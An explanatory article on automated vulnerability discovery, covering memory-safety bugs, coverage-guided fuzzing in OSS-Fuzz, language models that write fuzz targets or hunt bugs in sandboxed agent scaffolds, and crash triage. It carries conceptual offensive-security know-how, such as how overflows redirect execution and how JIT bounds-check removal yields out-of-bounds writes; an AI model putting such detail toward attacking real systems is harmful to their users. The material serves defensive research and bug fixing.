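# Automated vulnerability discovery with AI: from fuzzing and crash triage to reasoning about program internals

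## What a software vulnerability is and how programs are searched for them

A software vulnerability is a bug that lets someone make a program do what its security rules forbid, such as reading another user's files or running code on someone else's machine. Automated vulnerability discovery uses software to look for such bugs. Developers and attackers both want to find them first, and both can use the same tools. A disclosed vulnerability normally receives a public identifier called a CVE. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 50,000 CVEs for 2025, up from over 40,000 in 2024. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about.

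For decades, automated searches for vulnerabilities relied mostly on fuzzing, which means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs and watching for failures. Since 2024, language models have also found vulnerabilities by reading source code, guessing at a flaw and testing the guess. Both methods have mainly found errors in how programs handle memory, so it is hard to judge either without knowing roughly how memory works.

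### Memory errors

A running program keeps its data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered bytes. A pointer is a variable that holds one of those numbers. C and C++ are called memory-unsafe because the programmer is largely responsible for making sure that every pointer leads to the right place. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java, Go and Python, add checks automatically, partly when the compiler translates the program and partly while it runs. This protection is incomplete because most of these languages also offer unsafe functions for tasks that need them, and they can call libraries written in C, as the US National Security Agency's guide *Software Memory Safety* (2023) points out.

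The share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors depends on the software and the year. Microsoft attributed 70% of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018 to memory errors, a figure still widely cited. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share in Google's Android operating system fell below 20% in 2025, after Google spent several years writing more and more of its new code in Rust. He estimates about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++ and 0.2 per million lines of Rust, though the Rust figure is based on a single near-miss in about five million lines. Operating systems, browsers and basic utilities still consist largely of C and C++.

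A program keeps most of its working data in two regions of memory, the stack and the heap. The stack holds the local variables of the functions that are running, along with each function's return address, which is the place in the code where execution continues when the function ends. The heap holds data that has to outlast a single function call. The program requests a block of heap memory and later gives it back, or frees it. A write that runs past the end of a variable on the stack can change a return address, and so change which code runs next. On the heap, the same mistake damages whatever object lies next to the block.

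Three mistakes come up again and again:

- An out-of-bounds access reads or writes outside the block it should stay in. Example: a program reads the tenth element of an array that has five.
- A use-after-free is the use of memory after the program has given it back. Example, from MITRE's *CWE-416*, an entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses: on an error the program frees a buffer, then passes a pointer to that buffer to the function that writes the error log.
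- An integer overflow occurs when the result of a calculation does not fit in the space reserved for it and wraps round to a small or negative number. Example, adapted from MITRE's *CWE-190*: a program multiplies the number of images by 10,000 bytes to get the size of a table, and with 32-bit arithmetic 429,497 images produce a request for only 2,704 bytes.

An integer overflow does not access forbidden memory by itself, but it leads to an out-of-bounds write when later code fills the table as if it had the full size. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks out-of-bounds writes fifth, use-after-free seventh and out-of-bounds reads eighth, behind three web application weaknesses at the top. Use-after-free nevertheless accounts for 14 vulnerabilities in the catalogue of those that attackers have exploited, the second-highest count of any weakness in the ranking.

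### Allocators, JIT compilers and kernels

The allocator is the part of a program or kernel that hands out memory and takes it back. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Allocation Guide* lists separate allocators for small chunks, large areas and whole pages. The effect of a memory error depends heavily on the allocator. It places blocks side by side, so an overflow from one lands in its neighbour. It also reuses freed blocks, so a stale pointer may soon lead to data that belongs to another part of the program. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a defence against both problems. The allocator gives neighbouring blocks different secret tags and changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, and the processor stops any access that carries the wrong tag. In the Android near-miss, the allocator had surrounded the block with guard pages, stretches of memory that no code may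 touch, which turned a silent overflow into a visible crash. The same faulty line can therefore be a minor problem on one system but exploitable on another, and anyone who reasons about a use-after-free has to work out what happened to the block between its release and the later access.

A JIT (just-in-time) compiler turns a script into machine code while the script runs. Browsers use JIT compilers to make JavaScript fast, partly by leaving out checks that the compiler has found to be unnecessary. Suppose a function reads an array element, converts it to a number and writes a new value to the same position. The compiler may drop the bounds check before the write because the position was valid during the read. But in JavaScript the conversion can run code from the script itself, and that code can shrink the array. If the compiler's rules don't account for this side effect, the machine code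 it produces can write out of bounds. The developers of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, use a bug of this kind to explain why their problem is unusual, though they add that this particular pattern is now mostly extinct. Rewriting the compiler in Rust would not help, because the compiler itself uses memory correctly and only its output is wrong. Any web page can supply the script. Every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays pages, and V8 was the source in 60% of them.

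The kernel is the privileged core of an operating system and manages memory, files and devices for every other program. The processor stops ordinary programs from accessing the kernel's memory or each other's, so a memory error in an application normally harms only that application. An error in the kernel can crash the whole machine or give one user access to another's files. Errors matter most at the kernel boundary, where data enters from user programs, devices or the network, because an outsider chooses that data. A flaw that lets an ordinary user of a machine gain administrator rights is called a local privilege escalation.

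### Logic bugs

Some vulnerabilities involve no illegal memory access. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model from the AI company Anthropic, defines a logic bug as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. A login function that admits people without a valid password has a logic bug, even though every instruction in it may be legal. Missing authorization, where a program never checks whether a user may do what they ask, rose from ninth place to fourth in MITRE's ranking in 2025.

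Memory errors are easier to confirm than logic bugs because they have a good oracle, which is a test that decides whether a run has exposed a bug. This oracle is a sanitizer, checking code that the compiler adds to stop the program at an illegal memory access. Logic bugs trigger no such check, so someone has to know what the program should have done to recognise one. Fuzzers therefore struggle with logic bugs, and Carlini's team concedes that it also loses its near-perfect means of validation when looking for them. The JIT example involves both kinds of bug, since a logic mistake causes a memory error.

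### From suspicion to fix

A reported number of "vulnerabilities found" can refer to suspicious places in the code, proven bugs, bugs judged serious, or bugs that developers have fixed. These totals may differ greatly.

FuzzingBrain V2, a system from Texas A&M University, separates suspected vulnerabilities from confirmed ones. Each entry starts as a description of suspect code and a score. A second stage traces how the program reaches that code and looks for checks that would make it safe. The system counts the entry as real only once it has a proof of concept, here an input that crashes the program. Sheng and colleagues formally define a location *v* in a program *P* as vulnerable if and only if there is an input *i* for which every run of *P* on *i* triggers a sanitizer-detected crash at *v*. This definition rules out invented bugs, but also most logic bugs and timing-dependent errors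 that crash the program on only some runs. The programmer's mistake may not be at *v*, because a sanitizer reports the bad access rather than the earlier mistake that caused it.

A crash also doesn't show how serious a bug is. Many crashes are of no use to an attacker, while a bug that looks harmless in the source code may be exploitable. Carlini and colleagues describe an overflow in the FreeBSD operating system that, judging from the source, a standard compiler protection should have made unexploitable. They noticed that the protection did not apply at that spot only when the model tried to exploit the bug. Their contractors also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. That is good agreement, but it doesn't measure what the model missed, because the contractors reviewed only bugs it had reported.

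Fixing vulnerabilities takes even longer. When Anthropic published these results in April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because people checked the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming volunteer maintainers with unverified claims.

### Static analysis, dynamic testing and human review

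Static analysis examines code without running it. A typical tool models how data moves through the program and searches for paths from a source of input to a dangerous operation. It can cover all of the code, including parts that no test reaches, but it raises many false alarms. The NSA says that even the best tools find only a portion of the memory errors in very simple programs. MITRE, by contrast, rates static analysis as highly effective against use-after-free errors, although it says that the method finds "some instances".

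Fuzzing is the best-known form of dynamic testing, which runs the program and observes what happens. Dynamic testing produces far fewer false alarms, because the tool reports something that actually occurred, but it tests only the code that its inputs reach. Sheng's team lists checksums, fixed marker values and multi-stage handshakes as typical obstacles. For example, an input that fails a checksum never reaches the code that runs after the check.

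A human reviewer reads a program with some idea of what it is for, and can notice when it breaks a rule that the code doesn't state. MITRE recommends manual analysis for checking the arithmetic behind memory requests and for finding weaknesses in design and business rules. Reviewers have limited attention and skip files they assume someone has already checked, and the FreeBSD overflow went undiscovered for 17 years.

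A language model can read code to work out what it is meant to do, roughly as a human reviewer does, and thousands of copies can read at once. Like static analysis, however, it may report bugs that do not exist. Much of the recent work gives the model a way to check whether the bugs it reports are real.

### Agents and scaffolds

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the code, compiling the program or starting a debugger, then reads the result and decides what to do next. The scaffold is the software around the agent that gives it tasks, tools and checks.

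Anthropic used a small scaffold for Claude Mythos Preview. It placed the target program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the agent a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The agent read code, formed a hypothesis and ran the program to test it, repeating as needed. It finished by either submitting a bug report with a proof of concept or stating that it had found no bug. Parallel copies of the agent each focused on a different file so that they would not all report the same bug, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain something interesting. A final agent then checked whether each reported bug was real and important enough to merit attention.

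FuzzingBrain V2 has a far more elaborate scaffold around its models. Separate agents divide the code by feature, look for suspicious points, merge duplicates, verify what remains and write inputs to trigger the bugs, while ordinary fuzzers run alongside. Sheng's team observed that models given several functions at once tend to concentrate on some and overlook others, so the agents examine one at a time. When a system like this finds a bug, the scaffold deserves some of the credit, but we can't tell how much from the bug alone.

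An agent can use a fuzzer as one of its tools, so the set of tools a system has is weak evidence of how it found a particular bug. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described how Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, searched for bugs in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. The model tried fuzzing and then reading the code, both without success. It finally found a bug by studying an old security fix and looking for places that still lacked it. Fuzzing and reasoning differ in where their information comes from. A fuzzer uses feedback from running the program. If an input reaches new code, for example, a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps it for further mutation. A reasoning system predicts from the source what a run would do, then runs the program to check the prediction.

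The same team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find a buffer overflow in CGIF, a library for GIF images. CGIF's code relied on compressed image data being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. But the compression method builds a table of patterns as it goes and inserts a reset code when the table is full, so in rare cases the output is longer than the input and overflows its buffer. Claude inferred this from how the compression works, then made a file that proved it. Tests could execute every line of CGIF and take every branch without exposing the bug, because it depends on a very specific sequence of operations.

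## Fuzzing in Google's OSS-Fuzz, and language models that write the tests

The name "fuzz" goes back to the autumn of 1988, when Barton Miller included a random-input tester in a list of projects for a graduate class at the University of Wisconsin. The idea came when one of the researchers logged in from home over a telephone line during a storm, and the rain added stray characters to the commands. Basic programs crashed when they should have printed an error message.

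Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, reproduced the effect on purpose by feeding random characters to 88 utility programs on seven versions of Unix. On each version that they tested fully, between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. Their oracle was crude because it passed any program that ended normally, whatever it had printed, and failed only those that crashed or looped forever. Even so, one of the bugs came from the same programming practice that had created a security hole used by the Internet worm of 1988.

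Random characters work poorly as tests for a program that expects an image or a font, because the program rejects nearly all of them at its first check. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer by Michal Zalewski, avoided much of this problem by measuring which code each input reached. Zalewski's blog post *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes running AFL on a program that reads JPEGs, starting from a text file that contained only the word "hello". The program rejected the file because of its first two bytes, but AFL eventually built valid JPEG images from it, which surprised Zalewski.

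libFuzzer, which belongs to the LLVM compiler project, applies the same method to individual functions of a library. It needs a fuzz target, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test, and it calls that target over and over without restarting. AFL later gained an equivalent called persistent mode, which can make fast programs run five or more times as many inputs per second, according to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, part of the manual for AFL's successor.

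Google combined these tools in OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software on Google's machines. The maintainers of a project write the fuzz targets, and the service runs them, reports failures and checks the fixes. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) reported that the trial phase had found 150 bugs, running about 4 trillion test cases a week. Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service covered 47 projects, processed 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities.

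### The coverage-guided loop

AFL and AFL++ share the same basic loop, which AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* sets out. The user supplies a few sample files to start a queue, and the fuzzer then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose an input.** The fuzzer takes a file from the queue. It favours small files that run quickly and that together cover everything reached so far.
2. **Mutate it.** The fuzzer flips bits, adds small numbers, writes in boundary values such as zero or the largest integer, deletes or copies blocks, or joins two files in the middle.
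3. **Run it.** The program processes the mutated file under strict limits on time and memory, so that one slow input doesn't hold up the rest.
4. **Record coverage.** Code that the compiler added to the program notes which jumps the run made from one block of instructions to the next. These jumps are called edges.
5. **Keep or discard.** If the run crossed a new edge, the mutated file joins the queue and becomes raw material for later rounds. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away. It saves inputs that crash the program separately.

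AFL records edges because the order of blocks matters. Runs through blocks A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks, but only the second jumps from B to D. To keep overhead low, the compiler gives each block a random number. At every jump, the program combines the two blocks' numbers into a position in a 64-kilobyte table and adds one to the counter there. In a program with 10,000 branches, about 7% of edges share a position with another edge, and in one with 50,000, about 30% do.

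AFL also uses the counters in step 5. It sorts them into ranges (1, 2, 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on) and keeps an input that moves a counter into a new range. A block that runs twice instead of once therefore counts as new behaviour, while a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not.

AFL reached far more code than blind mutation did in a test on GNU patch, a program that applies changes to text files. A fuzzer without feedback reached 265 edges from a dummy file, while AFL's full method reached 2,597 in a comparable number of runs.

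A small calculation explains most of the difference. Suppose a program rejects any file that does not begin with one particular four-byte constant. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible constants, and random guessing needs about that many tries on average. At 500 runs per second, a speed the AFL++ manual describes as good, that takes 99 days.

If the program instead compares the bytes one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, the fuzzer needs at most 256 tries to get the first byte right. The run then continues to the second comparison, which is a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps the file and no longer has to guess the first byte. Each remaining byte also takes at most 256 tries, so the whole constant takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or about two seconds. For a constant of *n* bytes, the search shrinks from 256ⁿ tries to 256*n*. A real fuzzer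 also wastes runs on changes to other parts of the file, but the saving is still large.

However, compilers usually generate a single instruction to compare all four bytes. A guess with three correct bytes then takes the same path as one with none, so coverage doesn't help. In *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016), a developer nicknamed laf-intel proposed having the compiler split large comparisons into small ones. AFL++ includes this technique, but it is off by default, according to its *README.laf-intel.md*. AFL can also detect such constants by looking for runs of bytes that all affect the path in the same way, and it then inserts them whole elsewhere.

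### How AddressSanitizer exposes silent errors

A fuzzer can use coverage to choose where to search next, but not to detect that a run went wrong. Miller's team relied on the operating system to stop a faulty program, but the operating system detects only some memory errors. A program that reads two bytes past the end of a heap block usually gets whatever data is there and keeps running.

AddressSanitizer, the sanitizer that OSS-Fuzz used from the start, makes the program crash on the same read. The compiler inserts a check before each memory access. The check looks up the address in shadow memory, a map in which each byte describes the state of eight bytes of the program's memory. AddressSanitizer also replaces the normal allocator with one that leaves forbidden zones on both sides of every block. When the program frees a block, the new allocator marks it as forbidden and delays its reuse.

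If a program reserves 40 bytes for ten numbers and then reads an eleventh, the address falls in the forbidden zone after the block. AddressSanitizer stops the program and prints the type of error, the size of the access and the chain of functions that led to it. It catches a read through a pointer to freed memory in the same way, as long as the freed block is still held back from reuse.

Google's launch announcement includes such a report for FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices. The report describes a two-byte read outside a heap block and gives the file and line number. The fuzzer found the error hours after a developer introduced it. Within a day, OSS-Fuzz notified the maintainer, the maintainer fixed the bug, and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix.

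AddressSanitizer misses some errors, such as an access that jumps over a forbidden zone into another live block, or one that uses a stale pointer after the allocator has reused the memory. The checks also slow a program to roughly half its speed, so developers use them for testing and normally leave them out of the released version.

### Neural networks inside the fuzzer

Before language models could write useful code, researchers used machine learning to improve the second step of the loop, choosing what to change. In *Learn&Fuzz*, Godefroid, Peleg and Singh (2017) trained a neural network on about 63,000 text objects from PDF files. The network predicted each character from the ones before it, so it could generate new objects that looked like real ones. They used these new objects to test the PDF reader in Microsoft's Edge browser.

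They found that learning conflicts with fuzzing, because a network that learns the format perfectly produces only valid files, which never exercise the code that handles errors. Their best method therefore broke the format on purpose. When the network assigned its chosen character a probability above 90%, the method replaced that character with the least likely one about a tenth of the time. This method covered 567,634 instructions, only 0.6% more than the 564,195 covered by random changes to existing objects. The main experiments found no bugs in the reader, which other fuzzers had already tested for months. A run of nearly five days, using a simpler combination of learned objects and random byte changes, found one stack overflow.

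*NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network to decide which input bytes to mutate. The network was trained to predict which edges an input would cross, and served as a smooth approximation of the program. Mathematical optimisation works best on smooth functions, where a small change in the input produces a small change in the result. In a program, changing a byte often has no effect until one value suddenly sends the run down another branch. For a chosen edge, NEUZZ calculated the gradient, which measures how strongly each input byte influenced the prediction, and mutated the bytes with the most influence. *NEUZZ* reported 31 previously unknown bugs in ten programs and three times the edge coverage of the ten fuzzers used for comparison.

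Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) did not reproduce these results in a larger test, reported in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*. They ran NEUZZ and its relatives on 23 programs, 30 times each, with every run lasting 24 hours. Plain AFL covered more code than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23. They also examined the predictions of NEUZZ++, their own improved version with the same type of network. On a library that reads the JSON data format, test inputs crossed only 12.7% of the listed edges on average, so always predicting "not reached" would be right about 87% of the time. The trained network was right 88% of the time. A more basic flaw was that the list contained only edges that earlier inputs had crossed, so NEUZZ could not deliberately aim at new code.

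Five of the six people behind NEUZZ replied in *When Revisiting is Wrong! Rebuttal* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024), which found several errors in the re-test. The re-test had run the other fuzzers in persistent mode but not NEUZZ, a wrong function name had crashed the neural network part of the program, and the final count had left out a directory of NEUZZ's test files. With these errors corrected, NEUZZ covered 2% to 34% more code than AFL on four programs.

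The reply weakens the case against NEUZZ but does not restore the original claim. The reported gains are far below a threefold increase, they come from four programs, and the comparison leaves out AFL++, the strongest fuzzer in the re-test. The objection about unseen edges also does not depend on the faulty set-up, because it concerns NEUZZ's design. Nicolae and colleagues observed that practitioners had not widely adopted fuzzers based on machine learning. Conventional fuzzers were fast and much easier to set up.

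### Language models that write fuzz targets

By 2023, OSS-Fuzz served over 1,000 projects and had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but on average it reached only about 30% of a project's code. More computing time could not increase this much, because a fuzzer can only reach code that its fuzz target calls, directly or indirectly. Maintainers, often volunteers, had to write each target by hand.

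A simple fuzz target for an XML library takes an array of bytes from the fuzzer, passes it to the library's parser as if it were a document, and frees the result. To test other functions, a target may first have to create several objects, connect them correctly and call functions in a certain order. Writing such a target requires understanding how the library is meant to work.

Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) describes how a language model took over the job of writing fuzz targets. A tool called Fuzz Introspector picked out promising code that existing targets barely reached. A framework put this code and information about the project into a prompt, and the model wrote a fuzz target. The framework then tried to compile the target and, if that failed, sent the error messages back to the model to fix. Once a target compiled, the framework ran it and measured whether coverage had grown.

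At first, none of the generated code compiled. After the team reworked the prompts, coverage rose by between 1.5% and 31% in the projects it tried. The largest gain was in tinyxml2, a small XML library, where line coverage rose from 38% to 69% without human help. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to do the same, and that covering every OSS-Fuzz project by hand would take several years. One generated target also led the fuzzer to CVE-2022-3602, an OpenSSL vulnerability in code that no earlier target had reached. This was encouraging, but developers had already fixed the vulnerability, so it is weaker evidence than a new bug would have been.

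In early 2024, Google released the framework as open source and reported better coverage in 160 of the more than 300 projects it had tried. The new targets had exposed two unknown vulnerabilities in the libraries cJSON and libplist, both of which had already undergone years of ordinary fuzzing. For many other projects, the model could not produce a working target.

Google made two main changes over the rest of the year. First, it built an index of the projects' code so that each prompt could include the relevant type definitions, examples of how other code calls the function, and existing tests. Without these, the model tended to make up the missing details. Second, Google automated more of a developer's routine. The model now ran each new target briefly, corrected obvious mistakes in it, ran it for longer and sorted the crashes by cause, but people still had to fix the vulnerabilities.

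In November 2024, Google announced that this work had found 26 new vulnerabilities. It had also increased coverage in 272 C and C++ projects by more than 370,000 lines in total, and in one project from 77 lines to 5,434. The best-known find was CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet depends on. The bug was an out-of-bounds memory access in the arithmetic for an uncommon type of elliptic curve. It had probably existed for two decades, and Google believed that the existing fuzz targets, written by people, could not have found it. Google reported it on September 16, and OpenSSL's developers published a fix on October 16. They rated it as low severity because few programs would let an outsider supply the values needed to trigger it.

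Google's announcement describes each of the 26 as "found with AI", and calls the OpenSSL bug one of the first that language models discovered in critical software. That description is generous, because the model wrote the code that connected the fuzzer to the library but did not have to identify a faulty line. A conventional fuzzer generated the inputs, and a sanitizer detected the illegal access. The model's code was still necessary, because the fuzzer could not have reached the OpenSSL bug through the older targets.

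OSS-Fuzz had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years, so the 26 amount to about 0.2% of the total. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 26 were in projects that the service had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. But Google's figures don't separate the benefit of having a model write the targets from that of having new targets at all. Engineers given the same time to write targets might have found many of the same bugs.

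A crash is good evidence of a bug only if the fuzz target uses the library correctly, and model-written targets sometimes don't. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) presents HarnessAgent, a system that generates targets for up to 300 functions per project and fuzzes each for an hour. HarnessAgent found real heap overflows in widely used libraries such as exiv2, lcms and libssh. It also produced false crashes, which were caused by mistakes in the targets. Many occurred because a target called an internal function before the library was in the required state.

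Existing targets can also be faulty, which hides real bugs rather than producing false reports. In spring 2026, the FuzzingBrain team, whose vulnerability finder uses both agents and fuzzers, reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them after checking OSS-Fuzz's existing targets. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists an out-of-bounds read in OpenSSL's code for the old DES cipher that had gone unnoticed for 25 years until the team repaired a broken target.

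### What fuzzing misses

Better targets don't help when the program rejects almost every input. Comparing values one byte at a time can get a fuzzer past a fixed marker value, but it helps much less with a checksum, because the correct checksum changes whenever the fuzzer alters the data it covers. In *T-Fuzz*, Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer propose removing such checks from the program so that the fuzzer can test the code behind them. Someone then has to determine whether a crash in the altered program can also happen in the original.

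Complex text formats pose a milder version of the same problem. If AFL has a list of a language's keywords, it can combine them at random, keep the combinations that reach new code, and gradually build valid statements in SQL or JavaScript. But the program will still reject a grammatical statement at a later stage if it is meaningless, for example because it refers to a table that doesn't exist.

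A second limit is that a line counts as covered even if it hasn't run under every condition that matters. A library with ten independent on-off options has 1,024 configurations, but a handful of them may be enough to execute every line. In cJSON, the generated target found a vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written target. The CGIF overflow was hard to find for the same reason. A coverage-guided fuzzer may even discard an input that would have led to such a bug, because the input covered no new edge.

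To catch logic bugs, a fuzzer needs an oracle, which is a way to determine the correct result. *SemFuzz* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives one for network software from published standards. A language model reads a standard and extracts rules, each with the response a program should give to a message that breaks it. For example, the encryption protocol TLS requires a certain field to come last in the list of extensions in a client's opening message. The model plans a message that breaks this rule, and ordinary code edits a recorded message to match the plan and corrects the length fields. If the server carries on as usual when the rule requires an error, SemFuzz reports a possible vulnerability.

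SemFuzz reported 16 potential vulnerabilities in seven programs. Ten were real, including five that were previously unknown. The best existing tool found five vulnerabilities in total. SemFuzz's other six reports were wrong, a far higher error rate than a sanitizer's. A sanitizer checks a fixed rule about memory, whereas SemFuzz depends on how the model interprets a standard written for people.

### OSS-Fuzz beside newer methods

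Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page reports that the project had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs by May 2025. Even the software it has tested most heavily still contains bugs. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes the security company AISLE, whose AI system discovered all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on January 27, 2026. AISLE also takes credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025. Years of continuous fuzzing had missed all of these bugs.

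Google nevertheless still treats fuzzing as essential. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, argue that agents that scan code often produce many false reports, and that running the best models continuously over large codebases costs more than most projects can afford. OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, is free for projects and has a false-positive rate near zero. They both work at Google, which runs the service, but their argument fits how fuzzing works. Each run takes a fraction of a second of computing time, and each crash comes with an input that a maintainer can rerun to see the failure and check the repair. The service also tests new code as developers add it, as the FreeType case showed.

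By then, the main difficulty for many maintainers was fixing bugs rather than finding them. In July 2026, Google connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind. When the fuzzer finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, CodeMender receives the crash details and the source code, looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then compiles the patched program, confirms that the crash is gone and runs the project's tests. During the trial phase, Google engineers also review each patch before a maintainer sees it, and projects that restrict AI-written code receive no patches.

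## How crashes are sorted, and what one Linux crash report missed

Before a developer or an AI agent can fix a bug that a fuzzer has found, someone has to identify it among many crashes. A fuzzer saves the inputs that crash the program and keeps mutating inputs. Once it can reach a faulty line, it usually reaches that line many more times by slightly different routes.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) measured how many crashing inputs a few bugs can produce. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small program that decodes the function names in compiled C++ code, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. They then built 812 versions of the program, one for each change to its source code, and ran every input on all of them. If an input stopped crashing the program after a particular change, they attributed it to the bug that change had fixed. Nearly all the inputs came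 from nine bugs. One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for only two, so a developer who looks at a random sample of the crashes will probably miss the rare bugs.

Crash triage turns a set of crashes into a list of bugs. It normally involves reproducing each crash, shrinking its input, grouping crashes that look alike, finding the cause and rating the severity.

### Reproducing a crash and shrinking its input

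A crash that nobody can repeat is hard to fix, and there is no way to test whether a fix works. Some crashes depend on timing, on what data was in memory, or on how the program was built. In *RootSink*, Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,341 records of crashes and other memory bugs in C and C++ software. They tried to reproduce 60 of the crashes by rebuilding the programs from source, but only 13 programs compiled in both the faulty and the fixed version, and 11 of the crashes recurred. In another sample of 100 crashes, all recurred when they used stored copies of the original builds. They counted a run as clean only if the log showed that the program had processed the input, since a program that fails to start would otherwise be counted as clean.

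The next step is to shrink the input. A tool deletes part of it, runs the program again and keeps the deletion if the same crash occurs, until it can delete nothing more. The tool has to check that the crash is the same because a shortened input may trigger a different bug. In *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching*, Green, Brown and Le Goues (2026) used a language-model agent to shrink inputs, predict the cause of each crash, rate its severity and mark duplicates. Their system reduced one crash, in a library for networked home devices, to a short program with six essential library calls. The maintainers fixed the bug and a group of related ones within 24 hours of the report.

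### Grouping crashes by call stack

The call stack at the moment of a crash lists the functions that were running, starting with the one that crashed, then the function that called it, and so on. Stack hashing groups crashes whose stacks have the same top few entries. The survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes this as one of the oldest and most widely used methods, but reports no known direct test of the assumption behind it, that similar crashes have similar causes.

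Klees and colleagues show that the assumption can fail by splitting one bug into several or by merging different bugs. Suppose a function called "format" damages some text and passes it to "prepare", which passes it to "output", where the program crashes. Two other functions call "format". If the tool compares three entries, it correctly groups these crashes. If it compares five, it separates them by which function called "format". If it compares only two, it also groups them with crashes from any other function that damages text before calling "prepare".

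In the cxxfilt data, comparing three stack entries produced 595 groups for nine bugs, or 66 per bug. About 16% of the stack hashes also matched more than one bug, and one rare bug had no hash of its own, so a developer who kept one crash per group could have lost it. AFL's method did far worse, producing 57,044 unique crashes for the same nine bugs, or more than 6,000 per bug. It counted a crash as unique if it crossed an edge that no earlier crash had crossed, or missed one that all earlier crashes had crossed. These figures come from one program, but they are a good reason to distrust any fuzzer's count of "unique crashes".

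*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact matching with a language model. For each crash, it gives the model the call stack with the functions' arguments, the call stack without them, and the sanitizer's report. The model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. GPTrace scales the three embeddings so that none outweighs the others, adds them, and groups crashes whose sums are close together.

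The test used about 327,000 crashes from 50 bugs in 14 programs. Stack hashing and GPTrace kept different bugs apart equally well, with an average purity of 98%, where purity is the share of crashes in a group that come from its most common bug. But stack hashing split crashes from the same bug into separate groups far more often. On average, 69% of crashes ended up in their bug's largest group, compared with 94% for GPTrace. For xmllint, a tool that checks XML files, stack hashing sorted crashes from eight bugs into 825 groups, and GPTrace sorted them into 22.

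The averages make both methods look somewhat better than they are. Four of the 14 programs had only one bug, so neither method could merge different bugs in them. In xmllint, a single bug caused about 79% of the crashes. Putting every xmllint crash into one useless group would therefore have scored about 79% for purity, compared with GPTrace's 83%.

Linux developers face the same splitting. Google's syzbot continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel with Syzkaller and has reported more than 13,500 bugs since 2017, according to *syzbot ci* (Nogikh, 2025). It names each report after the type of error and the function where it occurred. In January 2020, a single mistake in ipset, part of Linux's firewall, produced seven reports. One, *KASAN: slab-out-of-bounds Read in bitmap_ip_list*, came from code that lists the contents of a set, and another, *KASAN: slab-out-of-bounds Read in bitmap_ip_gc*, came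 from code that removes expired entries. (KASAN is the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer.) Kadlecsik explains in *netfilter*, the change that fixed all seven, that ipset had miscalculated how much memory to request, and several functions then read past the end of the block.

### From the crash to its cause

To find the cause, someone has to trace the illegal access back to an earlier mistake, which may be in another function or file. Sijwali and colleagues give an example from pjsip, a library for internet calls. One function checks that the declared length of a message field fits in the remaining data, but does not count a four-byte header. A copy operation three calls deeper then reads past the end of the buffer, and the sanitizer reports that copy instead of the faulty check. In half of the 1,954 crashes that the team reproduced, the developer's fix did not touch the file where the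 program crashed.

To locate causes automatically, the team split each fix into pieces and applied them one at a time to the faulty program. A piece that stops the crash by itself marks a place where a repair works, though not necessarily the original mistake. Two raters examined 53 such places. One judged 68% of them to be the actual defect, and the other judged 92%. Neither rater was a security specialist, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that "root cause" is partly a matter of judgement.

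An AI-written patch that added an extra length check just before pjsip's copy would stop the crash and pass any test that only replays the crashing input, but it would leave the faulty check in place. Researchers have therefore tried to make language models explain a crash before anyone acts on it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), for example, instructs its patching agent to state the path from the input to the crash, the function at fault and why its fix addresses the cause.

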